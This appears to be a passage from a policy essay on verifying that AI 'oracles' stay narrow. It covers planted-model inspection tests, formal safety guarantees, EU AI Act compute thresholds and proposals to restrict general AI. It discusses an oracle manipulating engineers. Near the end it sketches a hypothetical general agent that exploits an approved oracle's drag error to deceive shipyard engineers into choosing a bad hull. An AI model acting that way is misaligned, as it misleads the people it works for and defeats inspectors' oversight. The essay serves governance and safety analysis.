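A negative result is more informative if the developer has measured how often the inspection method detects a human model when there is one. To measure this, the developer could train several copies of the oracle on extra text about people, then give them to inspectors along with clean copies. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the real oracle has a useful human model. If the inspectors detect 95% of the planted models and raise a false alarm on 10% of the clean copies, finding nothing in the real oracle reduces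 that chance to about 1.4%. If they detect only half of the planted models, with the same false alarm rate, the chance is still about 12%.

These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that a model of humans the oracle learned on its own would be as easy to find as a planted one. It might well be harder to find, since a few hints scattered through engineering reports could leave a fainter trace than whole psychology books. The developer could allow for this by planting less and less material until the inspectors began to miss it.

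### What a formal guarantee would require

The strongest evidence would be a proof. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes a family of approaches that aim for one, or at least for a reliable upper limit on the probability of harm. Each has three parts:

- A **world model** describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings.
- A **safety specification** says which effects are acceptable.
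- A **verifier** checks that the system meets the specification according to the world model, and produces a proof or a comparable guarantee.

The world model can leave out details that don't matter to the specification, and it can be deliberately pessimistic where the truth is uncertain. For a program that controls a valve, the model might cover only the pipes, the pressure and the worst leak that anyone considers possible.

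A guarantee against manipulation is much harder to give. If the specification says that the oracle's answers must never mislead an engineer into approving a bad design, the world model has to predict how engineers react to what they read. The developer would need a mathematical theory of human judgement to prove that her oracle couldn't exploit it. Nobody has such a theory, and an oracle supplied with one would have a much better model of humans than before.

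The pessimistic option is to assume that *any* English text might mislead somebody, so the oracle could meet the specification only by not writing English. A system that takes the dimensions of a hull and returns one drag figure would meet it and still be useful. Its developer could prove from the design alone that it can't write a persuasive letter, without examining what the network had learned. She would still have to check that the figure is right, because a ship designed with a wrong one could sink.

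A model's size also limits how much it can know, however it is trained. A network with one million parameters of 16 bits each holds at most two megabytes, far too little for an encyclopaedia. But tiny networks can predict people's choices in psychology experiments, which suggests that two megabytes could hold a fair amount about people. A seven-billion-parameter oracle would have room for 14 gigabytes, so its size would rule out very little.

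Most work since 2024 has gone into the tools. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has funded Safeguarded AI, a programme under David Dalrymple, the proposal's lead author, to develop world models and verifiers. Researchers can already prove useful facts about some small networks. They have shown, for example, that the advice one network gives pilots on avoiding collisions meets certain requirements over whole ranges of speeds and positions. The theorem about Scientist AI is closer to the original ambition, but it depends on two quantities that nobody has measured in a real system.

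Critics such as Andrew Dickson object that a proof covers only the mathematical model, while the harm happens in the world. Dickson also doubts that anyone could measure the world accurately enough for the guarantee to hold in complicated settings. Supporters can reply that engineers already rely on imperfect models of bridges and aircraft, and allow a margin for what the models omit. That reply works best where the physics is well understood and experience has shown how large the margin should be, as centuries of building have for bridges. Nobody has comparable experience with people reading a superhuman oracle's answers.

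## How outsiders could tell a narrow system from a general one

A developer who has tested her oracle, filtered its data and probed its activations may honestly believe that it is narrow, but she also wants to sell it, so other people have little reason to rely on a check that only she can make. The fifth premise of the argument for limited domains is that someone can verify the restriction. To do that, a regulator or an independent auditor would need a rule for deciding what counts as narrow and enough access to the system to apply it.

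### The European Union's test

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, defines the opposite kind of system. A "general-purpose AI model" is one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. A company can't easily tell from this whether its own model qualifies. In the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission decided that listing all the relevant tasks wasn't feasible, and chose a test that companies can apply more easily. It normally considers a model general-purpose if:

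- training the model took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic, and
- the model can generate language, or turn text into images or video.

Developers typically use about 10²³ FLOP to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. The Commission gives language special weight because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. Speech and computer code count as language.

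Some very large models don't qualify as general-purpose. The Commission's examples include a weather model and a chess program, each trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, which are excluded because they generate neither language nor pictures. A speech-transcription model trained with the same amount of compute does generate language, but the Commission would still exempt it if transcription were all it could do well. AlphaProof might need the same exemption if it were large enough, because it writes its proofs in code. A model below the compute threshold still counts as general-purpose if it turns out to have general abilities.

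The Commission's draft set the threshold at 10²² FLOP, and Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the final version raised it to 10²³. The Commission explained that its examples of smaller models had come from academic and non-profit researchers, not the developers the law was meant for. The threshold was still 10²³ in July 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

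This test determines which companies must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. If it misclassifies a model, a company either does unnecessary paperwork or skips paperwork it should have done. A rule for who may build a superhuman oracle would need to be much more accurate.

### Proposals to restrict general AI

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2025), proposes such a rule. It calls for the United States and China to lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence. The coalition would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. It would also ban research that could lead to more capable general AI, but exempt safe work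 on particular applications. The main example is self-driving cars. Officials would still have to decide whether the exemption covered a car that could also discuss politics with its passengers.

Inspectors would mostly examine hardware. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips. They would also check that medium-sized training runs used only approved methods. Governments would interview researchers and encourage whistleblowers.

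Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues in his essay *Keep the Future Human* that the greatest danger comes from systems that combine autonomy, generality and very high capability. He would forbid that combination but allow narrow systems and even smart, general oracles, as long as the oracles were passive. This conflicts with the 2012 argument that a general oracle is dangerous because of what it can say. Aguirre does warn that systems with two of the three features would take major efforts to manage.

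He also proposes stricter legal liability for AI developers, with exemptions for some systems, including narrow ones. *Keep the Future Human* defines a narrow system as one with "a fixed and quite limited scope of tasks" that its developers designed and trained it for. It's unclear how this would apply to TranslateGemma, whose developers trained it for translation but deliberately kept some of its general abilities. A court might have to decide after the system had caused harm.

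*Keep the Future Human* suggests getting evidence from *attested training*, in which the training process produces a cryptographic proof of the code, data and amount of computing that went into a model. This would make it much harder for a developer to lie about the training data. An inspector would still have to work out what the model had learned from that data.

*A Narrow Path*, a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, is meant to protect people from extinction by AI for at least 20 years. That is a long time for a rule based on computing power to last. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. Over 20 years, that would be a factor of about 3.5 billion, and a laptop could do in minutes what now takes 10²⁴ FLOP. The trend may well slow down, but after even three years of it, developers could do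 with 10²⁴ FLOP what previously took 2.7 × 10²⁵. This is why Scher and colleagues want to restrict research as well as computing, though they say they dislike the idea.

### How well the easy tests work

Outsiders can estimate training compute without understanding anything about how a model works. A common rule of thumb is

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

O'Brien and colleagues' models have 6.9 billion parameters and learned from 550 billion tokens, which took about 2 × 10²² FLOP. They learned from general text and can write about many subjects, but they are well below the EU threshold. Llama 3.1 8B is only slightly larger but learned from about 15 trillion tokens, which took about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, well above the threshold. Training the hypothetical fluid-dynamics oracle with seven billion parameters on three trillion tokens of simulations and engineering text would take about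 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, also above the threshold. So the only one of these systems built to be narrow would count as general-purpose unless its developer could show that it was an exception, while O'Brien and colleagues' models would not.

Output type is a better guide at one extreme. A system that can return only a drag figure can't write speeches, however much computing went into it. But the program that picks a political message for each voter doesn't generate language either. The EU test would correctly classify it as not general-purpose, but it could still be unsafe.

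The AI Act covers risky uses separately, with rules that depend on a system's intended purpose. According to Mayer Brown, regulators would look for that purpose in the provider's own instructions, advertising and technical documents. Those documents are a sensible basis for deciding who is responsible when a product causes harm, but they are weak evidence of what a system can do, because a company can rewrite its advertising without changing the model.

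Testing abilities directly would come closer to what the 2012 argument requires. Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, developed an approach of this kind in a study for the Commission's research service. A related paper, *A Framework for the Categorisation of General-Purpose AI Models*, describes testing a model in four areas:

- attention and searching for information
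- understanding and expression
- forming concepts, learning and abstraction
- quantitative and logical reasoning.

The researchers then combine the results into a single measure of generality.

A single overall score can obscure the ability that matters most. Suppose a regulator scored a system out of 10 in each area and took the average. A mathematics oracle with 9 for reasoning and 1 for everything else would average 3, and so would a persuader with 9 for understanding and expression and 1 for everything else. An inspector concerned about manipulation should look at the separate scores and test persuasion itself.

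In 2025 the EU's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, thought benchmarks were still "too immature" to classify models reliably, as Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines* reports. The Commission has said it may use benchmarks in future.

### What inspectors would need to see

The access that inspectors have determines which claims they can check.

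| Access | What inspectors could learn | What they still wouldn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Compute records | How large the training run was | What the model learned |
| Training data | What the model had a chance to learn | What it worked out from scattered clues |
| The right to ask it questions | Some of the things it can do | Skills that those questions didn't bring out |
| The weights | How quickly it picks up forbidden skills, and whether probes find a human model | Skills that nobody thought to look for |

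An auditor who can only send questions can't carry out most of a serious test plan, because she can't retrain the oracle or examine its activations. The developer may refuse to hand over the weights, since a thief could quickly copy years of work. The auditor also has to keep her questions secret. The two sides could run the tests on a sealed computer that both had inspected. They would have to trust the computer, but that is easier than trusting each other. The weights and questions would stay inside it, and only the scores would come out.

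European regulators already have some of this access. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that companies must document how they trained and tested a general-purpose model, what data they used and how much computing it took, and give this documentation to the AI Office on request. The AI Office can also demand further information, and evaluate the model itself if the answers are insufficient. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the Commission first used its power to demand information in August 2026. Some of the requests went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published detailed summaries of their training data. If companies are slow to provide a summary, regulators will probably find it harder to get the data itself.

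These powers apply to companies that provide general-purpose models. A company that claimed its oracle was narrow could argue that they didn't apply to it, even though that is when a regulator would most need to check.

EU law handles this better for the most advanced models. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic" risks, meaning risks large enough to affect society as a whole. A company can contest this, but it has to supply the evidence. The European Commission strongly advises companies to include any information that bears on the model's abilities, such as its size, how they selected the data and which tools they expect it to use. The Commission won't reclassify a model because of its safeguards, since the model still has the abilities that make it risky. A regulator could treat claims that an oracle is narrow the same way, and reject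 a filter or a tendency to refuse as evidence.

### Checking again after changes

An inspector's approval applies only to the version she inspected. She can publish a *hash* of its weights, a short code calculated from them that would almost certainly change if anyone altered a single number. Customers who run the oracle on their own computers can then check that they have the approved version.

The fine-tuning experiments on GPT-4o and the protein models showed that small changes can matter a great deal. Under EU law, however, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third as much computing as the original training. If the same rule applied to the fluid-dynamics oracle, a customer could train it on almost a trillion tokens of speeches and sales manuals without triggering a new check. The oracle's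 test plan allowed only 300 million tokens for trying to bring out forbidden skills.

The EU set its limit high to spare small developers unnecessary duties, not to ensure that systems described as narrow stay narrow. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) explore judging modified models by changes in their behaviour instead. That approach suits oracles better, though inspectors would have to retest a model to see whether its behaviour had changed.

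The EU's procedure for the most advanced models is also stricter. If the Commission accepts a company's argument that its model doesn't pose systemic risks, the company must notify the Commission again when the relevant facts change substantially. An approval for a narrow oracle could work the same way and also expire on a fixed date. *Keep the Future Human* describes hardware that runs a model only for a licensed amount of use, which would let a regulator withhold the next licence until inspectors had repeated their tests.

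An oracle can also become part of a more general system without any change to its weights, a situation Sarma and Hay warn about. Suppose a general AI agent runs a shipyard's design office and sends its calculations to an approved fluid-dynamics oracle. The agent discovers that the oracle underestimates drag for one unusual bow shape. To get the yard to choose a bad hull, the agent could propose that shape and cite the oracle's figures. The engineers might accept the figures because inspectors had approved the oracle.

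The hash wouldn't reveal this, because the oracle is still the approved version. The approval therefore has to specify who or what may send the oracle questions, and any AI system newly connected to the oracle should be tested together with it. Inspectors should also check that the oracle is accurate in its own field, even if they are certain it is narrow. Sarma and Hay point out that a larger system with more robust components would have fewer weaknesses to exploit.

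### Whether to have an exemption at all

Any exemption for narrow systems gives companies a reason to make general ones look narrow. A company could replace its chatbot's free text with a choice from 10,000 numbered replies and claim that it no longer generates language. Another could widen its oracle's permitted field a little each year, from fluid dynamics to heat transfer, then to engineering, then to managing engineering projects, which requires a good understanding of people. An inspector who compared each step only with the one before might find it reasonable.

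But a rule without an exemption would treat a weather model like a chatbot. The Commission's example weather model used 100 times the computing level at which Scher and colleagues' monitoring would begin. If regulators refused to approve such models, people would get worse storm warnings for very little gain in safety. Developers would also lose one of their main reasons to build a narrow system instead of a general one.

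An exemption is therefore worth having, and it should be easiest to get for systems designed to predict only physical things, such as air pressure or the shape of a protein. Inspectors could confirm that limit without understanding everything the network had learned, though they would still have to consider misuse. An oracle that reads and writes English should have to pass the full set of tests, with the burden of proof on the developer. The same should apply to a program that chooses what people see, even if it outputs only a number.
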